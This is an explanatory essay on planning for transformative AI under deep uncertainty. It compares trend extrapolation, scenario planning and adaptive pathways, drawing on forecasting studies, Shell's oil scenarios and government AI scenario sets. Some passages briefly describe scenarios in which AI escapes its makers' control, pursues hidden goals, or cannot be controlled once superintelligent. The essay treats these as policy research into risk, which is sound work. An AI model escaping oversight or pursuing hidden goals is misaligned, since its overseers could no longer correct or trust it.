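# Scenarios, trend extrapolation and adaptive pathways in planning for transformative AI

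## Planning for transformative AI when the odds are disputed

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Experts disagree about when it will arrive and how fast society will change afterwards, but governments, AI companies and funders have to prepare while the disagreement lasts. For example, a government agency with one budget round and a little legislative time this year could fund a team to test new AI systems for dangerous abilities before release, draft emergency powers that would let ministers shut down a dangerous system, or wait for more evidence.

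Each choice takes years to have an effect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that testing before release needs staff who can judge the systems, and companies willing to give them access. (Their study, for the American policy institute RAND, synthesises the forecasting literature; language models drafted most of the text and the authors checked it.) A law has to go through drafting, consultation and a vote, and the office that would use it then needs staff. Waiting helps only if evidence settles the matter while there is still time for more than the bluntest responses, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to lift before transformative AI arrives.

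How good the three options look depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. If it is three years off, the testing team is just about ready, the emergency powers may be badly needed and waiting was a mistake. If it is twenty years off, waiting has done little harm, and a law written around today's companies and technology may be out of date. The testing team looks best of the three because it has work to do in both cases, and Sarma and colleagues class evaluation capacity as worth building on any timeline. They also argue against hurrying, on the grounds that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones and that premature regulation tends to favour large incumbents over start-ups. They concede that if human-level systems arrive within one to four years, as some heads of AI companies expect, many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time, so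 the testing team's value also depends partly on the date.

### What the forecasts are about

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Under his detailed definition, AI systems qualify if they can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They also qualify if they can do the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. AI technologies such as surveillance or autonomous weapons qualify too if they drive the transition themselves.

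AI could be transformative without resembling a person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, or most economically valuable work, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds people in virtually every domain. A system that could only read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments would be neither, yet it might well be transformative. Ord uses a cruder marker, something like the point at which AI has doubled the global rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable. He considers this the date planners need because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be disrupted.

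A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI arrives, ideally a probability distribution. Ord's has its median at 2038, and its middle 80 per cent runs from 3 to 100 years away. The spread matters more to the agency than the median does. Suppose the emergency powers need five years from first draft to working office. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at roughly one in five, so there is roughly a one in five chance that the powers come too late, even though the agency would have about seven years to spare judging by the median alone.

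Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months, and a slow one takes years or decades. Writers often use other bounds, which causes a good deal of confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known, meant minutes to days by "fast" and decades to centuries by "slow". The researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which would still be extraordinarily quick by historical standards. Tom Davidson, in work for Open Philanthropy, measures from an earlier point, when AI can readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, to when it can automate 100 per cent. Takeoff speed matters to governments because it affects how much time they have to react. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that Bostrom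 expected a slow takeoff to give institutions time to respond and to let people test somewhat stronger systems step by step.

Forecasters disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widely sold products use it, and when it measurably affects society. These dates can be far apart. For example, electricity raised productivity in American manufacturing as a whole only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Wording alone can also change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task.

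The argument continues even when definitions are clear. Some researchers think that present methods will reach general intelligence with more computing power and data, and others think the field needs new ideas first. They also disagree about how quickly firms and public services would absorb very capable systems, and about whether AI that does AI research would set off a feedback loop that squeezes years of progress into months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that extending the past decade's trends over the next gives forecasts that "sound like science-fiction", while a rival school expects a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions.

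### Deep uncertainty

Analysts call this last condition deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model of how the system works, the probabilities of its important quantities, and how to value the possible outcomes. In AI policy, arguably all three are unknown or disputed. The agency's advisers may disagree about whether a feedback loop is possible, how likely it is by 2030, and how to weigh a delayed medicine against a prevented disaster.

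Deep uncertainty differs from ordinary risk, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from uncertainty in 1921. An insurer with fifty years of records on house fires does not know which house will burn, but it knows the odds well enough to set a premium. Deep uncertainty also differs from a shortage of data. An insurer that opens in a new town has no records, but its staff agree on which records they need and how to interpret them, so a few years of claims will solve the problem.

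New data on AI may not settle the dispute. If the share of AI research done by AI systems doubled within a year, one reader might conclude that the feedback loop had begun, while another might reply that the extra automation may be just what it takes to keep progress at its present pace, a possibility that Sarma and colleagues explicitly allow. Economic statistics are also ambiguous, because weak productivity growth fits both a technology that spreads slowly and the early years of one that will later transform the economy. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel (2013) note more generally in *Deep uncertainty* that uncertainty can persist even when information is plentiful, and that new knowledge sometimes increases it by revealing things nobody had known to doubt.

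A planner can always write down some odds, even when experts disagree. Ord does so, and he argues that the disagreement is a reason to give a wide range of dates. Anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see the matter more clearly, which in his view they do about half the time. RAND objects to methods that predict first and act afterwards because it believes they breed overconfidence. Neither would let the agency plan for a single date, and Ord is equally critical of officials who hear that the range is wide and then pick whichever year suits them. They disagree about whether the odds, once written down, are reliable enough to calculate with.

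### Three kinds of advice

The agency could ask for help from people who practise three different methods, and it would receive three different products.

Trend extrapolation gives the agency a number with an error range. The forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. The method comes from technology forecasting, where the best-known curve is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. One widely used measure for AI is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system completes half the time, measured by the hours skilled people need to do them. The research organisation METR found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. If it doubles every seven months, the horizon grows eightfold in 21 months; if it doubles every four months, that takes only a year. An honest forecaster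 reports the whole range, from 12 to 21 months. The agency cannot learn from this forecast whether any of its three options would help, because a date contains no information about the effects of policy.

In scenario planning, the agency's staff describe several internally consistent ways events could unfold, without offering any of them as a prediction. They might write one scenario in which progress stalls, one in which AI spreads over decades much as the internet did, and one in which automated research produces a takeoff within months. They then judge the same options against every scenario and look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well in all of them even if it is best in none. Herman Kahn brought scenarios into planning at RAND in the 1950s, while studying how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Planners at the oil company Shell later brought the method into business.

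An adaptive pathway is a sequence of actions with triggers. The agency funds the testers now and drafts the emergency bill, but holds the bill in reserve. Meanwhile it monitors a signpost, a quantity that helps to tell which future is unfolding, and acts when the signpost reaches a trigger value fixed in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest two suitable triggers. If AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that there is plenty of time. Dutch and British flood planners developed pathways for sea defences, which take decades to build and must protect against a rise in sea level whose pace is uncertain. RAND contributed work on adaptive policy, including a technique for finding the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were false.

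Many planners use more than one of these methods. An adaptive plan requires someone to guess how soon a trigger might arrive, and a set of scenarios usually includes a few extrapolated trends. The methods still rest on different beliefs about four questions.

### Where the methods part

Trend extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. But the link between computing power and model performance has held over several orders of magnitude, and Moore's Law held for decades. Moore himself thought his law was partly self-fulfilling, because chip makers knew they would lose to competitors if they fell behind it. How much weight the agency can give its extrapolated figure depends on whether similar competitive pressure sustains AI trends and whether rising test scores track the ability that planners care about.

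Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, and Sarma and colleagues want AI treated the same way. A vivid scenario can help people prepare, but it can also mislead them. *AI 2027*, a detailed account of how automated research might escape its makers' control, was meant to illustrate one important possibility, but according to Forethought's essay many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. Comparing people who planned with scenarios to people who planned without them is necessary to tell whether scenarios improve decisions or only make planners feel better prepared.

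People may also fail to act when a trigger is reached, or act too late. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers in their summary, but a later chapter warns against automatic trip wires because AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests meant to last for years without any dramatic change in policy. Acting in time depends partly on whether the lead time, from the decision to act until the action takes effect, is shorter than the warning time, from the trigger to the harm. If the emergency powers need three years and the takeoff lasts eight months, a trigger set at the start of the takeoff is useless however promptly ministers respond.

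The last question is whether a plan needs probabilities. The orthodox rule is to weight each outcome by its likelihood and choose the option with the best average. Many specialists in deep uncertainty accept this rule where the odds are well established, but where the odds are guesswork they prefer strategies that do well enough across many futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether this alternative relies on unstated probabilities. Suppose the agency tests a plan against four futures and the plan passes in three. If the agency concludes that the plan is robust because it works in most futures, it has in effect treated the four as equally likely. If its staff happened to write three scenarios of early arrival and one of late, it has also treated early arrival as three times as likely as late. Defenders can reply that an analyst may instead test a plan against a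 range of probability distributions. That avoids naming a single set of odds, though somebody must still decide which sets are plausible enough to include.

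## The case for trend-based forecasting

Anyone who funds a testing team or holds an emergency bill in reserve is betting on how soon transformative AI will arrive. Supporters of trend-based forecasting want that bet to rest on a measured trend, with an error range checked against past forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue that good plans depend on knowing the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and that a single predicted figure can be dangerous if people take it too seriously. Planners usually get their figures from experts, who tend to follow one another, draw on the same information and sometimes have a stake in the answer. Outsiders also have great difficulty checking how accurate experts are. For several decades, for example, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond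 would still consult experts, but alongside a method with a known error rate.

### From measurements to a forecast

The forecaster starts by choosing an indicator, which should mean the same thing throughout the data. The price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1960 is comparable with its price in 2010, but television sets have improved so much that their fall in price understates the progress. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) use unit cost to compare very different products, though they concede that a modern transistor is hardly the same product as an early one. The time horizon used for AI is meant to be a stable unit.

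Next the forecaster takes logarithms. An indicator that reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years has base-2 logarithms of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which lie on a straight line, and each increase of 1 is one doubling. The slope of the line is the number of doublings per year, and twelve divided by the slope is the doubling time in months. A doubling time of seven months means 1.71 doublings a year. Three more years at that pace would be 5.1 doublings, or about a 35-fold increase.

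The simplest way to fit the line is least squares, which finds the line closest to all the points. The forecast then starts from the line even if the latest measurement is well off it. Solar costs had been rising when Nagy and colleagues made a forecast from data ending in 2009, so their predicted cost for the following year dropped sharply below the last one on record. Farmer and Lafond prefer a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

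y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the indicator, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock. A shock in one year shifts the forecast for every later year, whereas a least-squares forecast returns to the trend line the next year. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the yearly changes, which is equivalent to drawing a straight line from the first measurement to the last. This version forecast more accurately on average, especially over short periods.

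No exponential lasts for ever, so many forecasters use an S-curve instead, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. It was the most common shape among the studies covered by *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field. The usual version is the logistic curve, Y = L/(1 + ae^(−bt)), where L is the ceiling, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so the data contain little information about the ceiling when planners most want it. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30 per cent of the curve is visible. It estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3 and 14 per cent of its eventual level. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to a young technology may therefore predict a plateau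 that the data do not support.

### How wide the error range should be

The forecaster does not know what shocks are coming. If the yearly shocks are independent and have standard deviation s, their variances add up, and after t years they contribute s²t. The forecaster does not know the true drift either, only an estimate from m past yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of s²/m, and because any mistake in it recurs every year, its contribution after t years is s²t²/m. The total is

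variance = s²(t + t²/m)

The table applies the formula to a seven-month doubling time. It assumes an illustrative volatility of half a doubling a year and six yearly changes, about as many as the AI time-horizon record contains for 2019 to 2025.

| Years ahead | Expected doublings | Standard error, in doublings | The same error, in months of progress | Growth, one standard error either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
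| 1 | 1.71 | 0.54 | 4 | 2.3 to 4.8 times |
| 3 | 5.14 | 1.06 | 7 | 17 to 74 times |
| 5 | 8.57 | 1.51 | 11 | 130 to 1,090 times |

The range of forecast growth is very wide, but the range of forecast dates is narrower, and planners mostly need dates. Suppose the agency needs two years to hire and train its testers and wants them in place before the indicator has risen 32-fold, or five doublings. That rise would take 35 months at the trend rate, so the agency expects to have eleven months to spare. The expected rise over two years is 3.4 doublings, with a standard error of 0.82, so the chance that the testers come too late is roughly 3 per cent.

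Six yearly changes are too few to estimate the volatility precisely, so a forecaster relying on them should replace the normal curve with Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails. This raises the risk to about 6 per cent. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tended to follow good years, and that the plain formula, which assumes independent shocks, understated squared errors by a factor of about two. If AI progress clusters in the same way, the error range should be about 1.4 times as wide, and the risk rises to a little over 10 per cent. That estimate is still useful to an agency deciding whether to hire now or next year.

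This analysis accounts for noise around a steady rate, but not for a change in the rate. Suppose the doubling time shortens from seven months to four just after the forecast. Three years then bring nine doublings instead of the expected 5.1, a miss of more than three and a half standard errors. Under the formula with normal shocks, the odds of such a miss are less than one in five thousand. The 32-fold rise arrives after 20 months, so the testers are late. The agency could not have seen this coming from the six yearly changes.

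Several of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data changed course, and they kept those breaks in when they measured forecast errors. They concluded that such breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. An error range widened to match their results therefore allows for ordinary breaks in a trend. It may not allow for AI that speeds up AI research, because their database covers chemicals, appliances and energy sources, none of which did research on its own successor.

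### The record outside AI

Researchers use hindcasting to test a forecasting method without waiting decades. They pick a past date, fit the curve only to data from before it, forecast the years that followed and compare the forecast with what happened. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to the complete record.

Nagy and colleagues hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data, and compared six formulas. One was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The others used annual production, a one-year lag or some combination of these factors. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so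 badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas, and they grew steadily as forecasts looked further ahead.

Wright's and Moore's laws performed almost equally well because production of almost every technology in the sample had grown roughly exponentially. If production doubles at regular intervals, Wright's law, which is based on production, and Moore's law, which is based on time, make the same predictions. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, confirmed this with 51 products and showed that, when production grows at a constant rate, the error formula for Wright's law reduces to the one above.

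Farmer and Lafond went beyond ranking formulas and tested whether the error ranges were right. They used 53 technologies and based each forecast on only six years of data to make as many forecasts as possible, which gave them 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. After they allowed for the clustering of good and bad years, the errors grew with the length of the forecast as predicted and had roughly the predicted distribution. Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to 17 years of data, as one would expect if rates of progress are fairly stable. If rates drifted quickly, old data would have made the forecasts worse. At long range, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though the evidence for that bias is thin for forecasts of up to about 11 years.

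Trend-based models also forecast costs better than experts did in a test on energy technologies. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from structured surveys of experts and the others from four statistical models based on time or production. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary of the study on CORDIS. The test was small, covering few technologies over at most ten years, and every method, including the models, was too pessimistic about almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this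 was probably because climate policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. That would mean the models missed a change in the rate at which costs fell.

Solar power is the best-known case. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, which is a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, and module prices have dropped by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated that trend and estimated only about a 5 per cent chance that modules would be as expensive in 2030 as in 2013. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most energy-economy models, which simulate the whole system in detail, have historically overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated their spread. A planner who had simply extrapolated the trend would probably have made better forecasts.

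The newest evidence concerns technology adoption. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled growth records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and forecast each from partial data. Even when a technology had reached only 5 per cent of its eventual level, the central forecast was typically within a factor of two, in some cases decades ahead. Forecasts this rough would be no use to a company setting next year's budget, but they would greatly help an agency unsure whether it has three years or twenty.

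When a technology is too new to have a trend, it may be better to ask experts to describe it than to ask them to guess its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much customisation they needed, then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies of that type. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

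### Do forecasters pick the trends that lasted?

Sceptics can reply that Moore's law and the solar power trend are famous because they continued. Open Philanthropy, reviewing the track record of long-range forecasts, noted that writers who think such forecasting feasible list forecasts that now look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list embarrassing failures. Large databases reduce this selection bias but don't remove it. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, but people are more likely to keep such records for a product that is selling.

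The selection in Farmer and Lafond is more direct. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose data did not show a statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They made the cut using each technology's full record, including the years that the hindcasts then treated as the unknown future. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known that it would fail this test, and many people at the time expected it to become cheap. Farmer and Lafond report that their main results hardly change when they vary which technologies they include, and they say their subject is technologies that are improving. Still, the tested error rates apply to a forecaster who already knows that the technology will improve. Wagenvoort and colleagues have a similar problem, because their sample contains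 only technologies that grew to maturity.

For AI, this suggests some caution about optimistic forecasts. People pay attention to AI trends because the trends have been steep, and a trend chosen for its steepness will tend to flatten. But the costs of the six energy technologies fell faster than forecast, so selection is not the only source of error, and a planner cannot simply reduce every prediction by a fixed amount.

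Forecasters can also influence the result through their choice of curve. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. A forecaster can assume that factory costs fall with worldwide production of all electrolysers, with production of one type, or with production in one region. Each assumption is defensible, but they lead to materially different projections even with the same learning rate.

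Forecasters can address much of this by publishing the indicator, the curve and the range in advance. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Because these forecasts are public, anyone can check them against actual costs and would notice if they were changed later.

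### Forecasts that bring themselves about

Another problem is that Moore's law may have been partly self-fulfilling, as Moore himself suspected. Chip makers and their equipment suppliers both planned around the curve, and from the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps setting out which tools and materials each generation of chips would need and by when. This planning probably made the trend steadier than the physics and engineering alone would have, so the trend's long run is weaker evidence that technologies keep to trends by themselves.

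Technologies other than chips also improve exponentially, however. The databases include polystyrene, ethylene, American milk and Japanese beer, all of which became cheaper at a fairly regular pace. Brewers are unlikely to have been trying to keep up with a published curve. Self-fulfilment may help explain why Moore's law was so regular for so long, but it cannot be the general reason technologies follow trends.

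A milder version of the effect may be widespread. Lafond and colleagues cite an argument that producing more leads firms to expect larger future sales and so to spend more on research, which lowers costs. This can happen even if the firms haven't seen any forecast. The loop is more visible in AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that the companies investing most are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm the predicted dates.

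A forecast that helps to make itself true is still correct, so a planner who only wants to know the date can use it. But if investors lost faith in rapid AI progress, they would cut the spending that sustains it, and the slowdown could be far larger than any past fluctuation. The error formula does not allow for such a change in the rate. Announcing a short timeline may also shorten it, so a government that wants more time should consider this effect before publishing one.

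A forecast based on the calendar can't help a government judge an intervention, such as a limit on the computing power used for training. Wright's law is more promising because a planner can enter a lower production figure and see the predicted effect on cost. Lafond and colleagues recommend it for policy questions, provided that production drives costs down. But lower prices can also increase sales, and therefore production. The data are rarely enough to settle this, because production has usually grown so smoothly that its effect is almost impossible to separate from that of time. To learn how much progress depends on investment, researchers would need periods when investment changed sharply, which is when extending the trend is least reliable.

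## The case for scenario planning

A planner can put an error range around a trend and still consider only one future. The range covers uncertainty about when the curve reaches a given level, but the planner assumes that companies, laws and alliances will stay much as they are today. Supporters of scenario planning think plans usually fail because of this assumption. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and managers learn to trust their forecasts, which then fail when a major shift makes whole strategies obsolete. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts had the American economy growing by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

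Wack had led Shell's study of the business environment for a decade. He wanted managers to treat uncertainty as permanent and to think through several futures that differ in what happens as well as when. He did not think that hiring better forecasters would help.

### The standard method

The best-known version of the method builds four futures from two uncertainties. Staff at the agency with three options begin by naming the decision they face, because it determines which uncertainties matter. They then list the forces that could affect it, such as investment, the supply of chips, public opposition, US-China relations, and the number of organisations able to build leading systems.

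Next, the staff sort the forces by importance and uncertainty. Important forces that are nearly certain belong in every scenario. Wack called them predetermined elements and compared them to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, from which one can predict when the flood will reach the cities downstream. For AI, data centres already under construction are one such element. The staff then build their scenarios from the two forces that are both important and uncertain. Suppose they choose the speed of AI progress and the number of organisations that hold the leading systems. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lays out five futures along much the same two axes.

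The staff then write a short account of each future and judge every option in each. Their results might look like this:

| Future | Testing team | Emergency powers | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, few holders | Useful if companies give access | Badly needed, and ministers can reach every holder | Costly |
| Fast progress, many holders | Useful, and testers can download many systems | Weak, because nobody can recall the copies | Costly |
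| Slow progress, few holders | Useful, with time to train staff | Seldom needed, and the law may date | Cheap |
| Slow progress, many holders | Useful | Seldom needed, and weak | Cheap |

The testing team is still worth having in every future. The value of the emergency powers varies between futures, and depends on more than when transformative AI arrives. The powers work well only if ministers can reach everyone who holds a dangerous system. An agency that had argued only about timelines could easily have missed this condition. For options like this, the staff can look for a part that takes little effort to do now, such as drafting the bill.

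Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario methods to AI, explains why planners should consider uncertainties in combination rather than one at a time. Someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, for example, but might want it sooner if AI turns out to be easy to control.

The grid depends on the staff's judgement about which axes to use and what goes in each cell. Wack found at Shell that uninformative axes lead to unhelpful advice.

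### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

Wack's first experiment was a grid for Shell's French company, around 1970. It crossed the supply of natural gas, large or small, with whether French oil policy would open up to foreign firms. He found that the four resulting scenarios led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". Four worldwide scenarios in 1971 were internally consistent and covered a wide range of outcomes, but Shell's top managers could not act on them.

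The planners therefore studied what the main oil producers wanted. They expected Iran's reserves to start shrinking within a decade, so Iran would gain by raising prices instead of output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and money in the bank loses value to inflation while oil in the ground does not. According to Wack, no producer had both large reserves and a large need for revenue. A cut in supply began to look inevitable, though nobody could say when it would come.

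In September 1972 Shell's planners gave top management two families of scenarios. In one, an oil disruption occurred in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement. The other assumed that there would be enough energy, in order to show how much luck business as usual would need. One of its members, nicknamed the three-miracles scenario, required large oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves to meet their customers' demand, and no war or accident anywhere, because there would be no spare capacity. Top management took notice, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the scenarios.

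In 1973 the planners made the disruption their baseline. They also kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure Shell's regret if it cut back too soon. Regret is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future. The oil embargo began that October, and Wack writes that it convinced any managers who still had doubts.

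This is good evidence that a small team can reason its way to a change that a company's normal planning has left out, and get the direction right while missing the date by about two years. It is weaker evidence about the size of the change. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, recalls that a Shell forecast of January 1971 put oil at no more than $2.75 a barrel in 1975. The highest of the January 1973 scenarios put it at $6.15. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, had privately guessed $10 to $12 and says the actual rise was in line with this. The scenarios widened Shell's view considerably, but his guess was still well above their range.

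Scenarios also contributed to an expensive mistake. One of Shell's 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power taking a much larger share of the energy market, and in 1973 the company bought half of a reactor business, Gulf General Atomics. Shell gave up its interest in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

The case cannot show whether scenarios made Shell more successful, because there is no record of how Shell would have done without them. Most of the people who tell the story worked there, and their memories differ. According to Wack, the planners were using the image of "the rapids" in 1973 to describe the coming turbulence, while Jefferson dates the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. In their history *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, report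 that top management largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s and that the practice came close to closure at least three times. They add that Shell never relied on the two-by-two grid, which people associate with the company because Peter Schwartz, a former head of its scenario team, later promoted it as a consultant.

### What AI planners call a scenario

In AI policy the word covers several kinds of document, and planners can go wrong by using one as if it were another.

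An exploratory scenario set describes several possible futures, none of which is a recommendation or a prediction. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, written for British officials. They combine six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to the best systems, how secure the systems are, how widely people adopt them, how many workers they displace, and how far nations cooperate. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it continues, and the two differ mainly in whether people still have a role in most work. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and pursues hidden goals.

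Slow Burn and Open Frontier make a useful comparison for the agency because AI is equally capable in both. But in Open Frontier, open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the best private ones, and attackers generally have the advantage over defenders. A plan based only on AI capability would treat the two futures alike. The office left British government policy out of all five scenarios so that departments could add their own and compare the results. It admits that the set mostly assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption. A department worried about very capable AI that hardly anyone uses would have to write that scenario itself.

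The Centre for Future Generations describes its five futures year by year, several with more than one ending. In The Plateau, the leading company bets on one last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending the run disappoints, investment collapses and people calmly put existing AI to use. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable system openly, and hackers remove its safeguards. The scenario is already out of date in one respect. Its progress flattens by late 2026 for lack of good data, but AI's actual time horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to figures the British office cites. Users of the European set should probably move the plateau later, as the British office did by placing its slowdown after 2028. Shell's planners also found that scenarios go out of date, and stopped producing them on a fixed schedule.

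In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a single detailed story based on the group's own forecasts. A story like this can show whether a chain of events is coherent, but a planner who wants to compare options needs to consider them in other futures as well.

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a future it recommends. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay it from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so each side can see what the other is doing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* website compares this plan with four other ways the United States could respond. The group calls its method scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds. If the writers struggle, the policy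 is probably weaker than it looked. The agency could test its emergency powers this way. Someone writing the scene in which a minister learns that a system is dangerous would soon have to decide who tells the minister, how the company responds in court, and what happens to copies held abroad.

Scenario scrutiny tests whether a plan could work at all, not whether it works in many futures. It also lets writers assume convenient political developments. In a comment on the launch post, one reader objected that the story has political leaders adopting the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028 and omits the possibility that the American government takes over the companies.

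### Putting options to the test

The British and European scenario sets are mainly for other people to use. Two other projects went further and asked groups of officials and experts what to do.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis exercise from RAND's Day After AGI series in which participants played advisers to the American president. They learned that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted government support. They debated options including capital investment, looser energy regulation, access for AI companies to classified data, measures to slow China down, and an understanding with China.

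RAND ran the exercise six times. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even one that bypassed normal government procedures. Those more worried about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of America's lead for an agreement. Despite this disagreement, the discussions suggested that the government needed to be able to judge for itself what AI systems at home and abroad could do, and to have an established way of working with the companies. Both needs are reasons to have something like the agency's testing team. Because all six runs used the same crisis, they show how beliefs change people's advice but not whether the same advice would suit a future in which AI progress stalls.

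A workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 covered more futures with about thirty officials, researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, match each scenario with its risks and possible responses:

- If AI stalls near its present level, governments promote its adoption and strengthen cyber defences.
- If AI advances but stays short of human level, they manage the disruption and coordinate regulation.
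- If several countries or companies control superintelligent systems, they cooperate to reduce the risk of war.
- If a single one does, they cooperate to ensure that the system serves humanity.
- If nobody can control superintelligence, they cooperate to prevent anyone from building it.

The paper's main advice is that governments should prepare for the whole range, including superintelligence within five years. It also recommends laying the groundwork for international cooperation now, which makes sense because cooperation is the response in three of the five futures. But the paper gives each future its own response. To test the options, planners have to judge every response in every future, as in the agency's table. Promoting adoption, for instance, suits the first future. In the second, one of the dangers is that people gradually hand over too many decisions to AI, so promotion could make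 matters worse unless governments also set limits. Cyber defences look useful in almost every future.

The earlier British scenarios, from 2023, produced some advice meant to apply more generally. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the report identified action on bias, public understanding of AI and international collaboration as likely to help.

### From millions of futures to five

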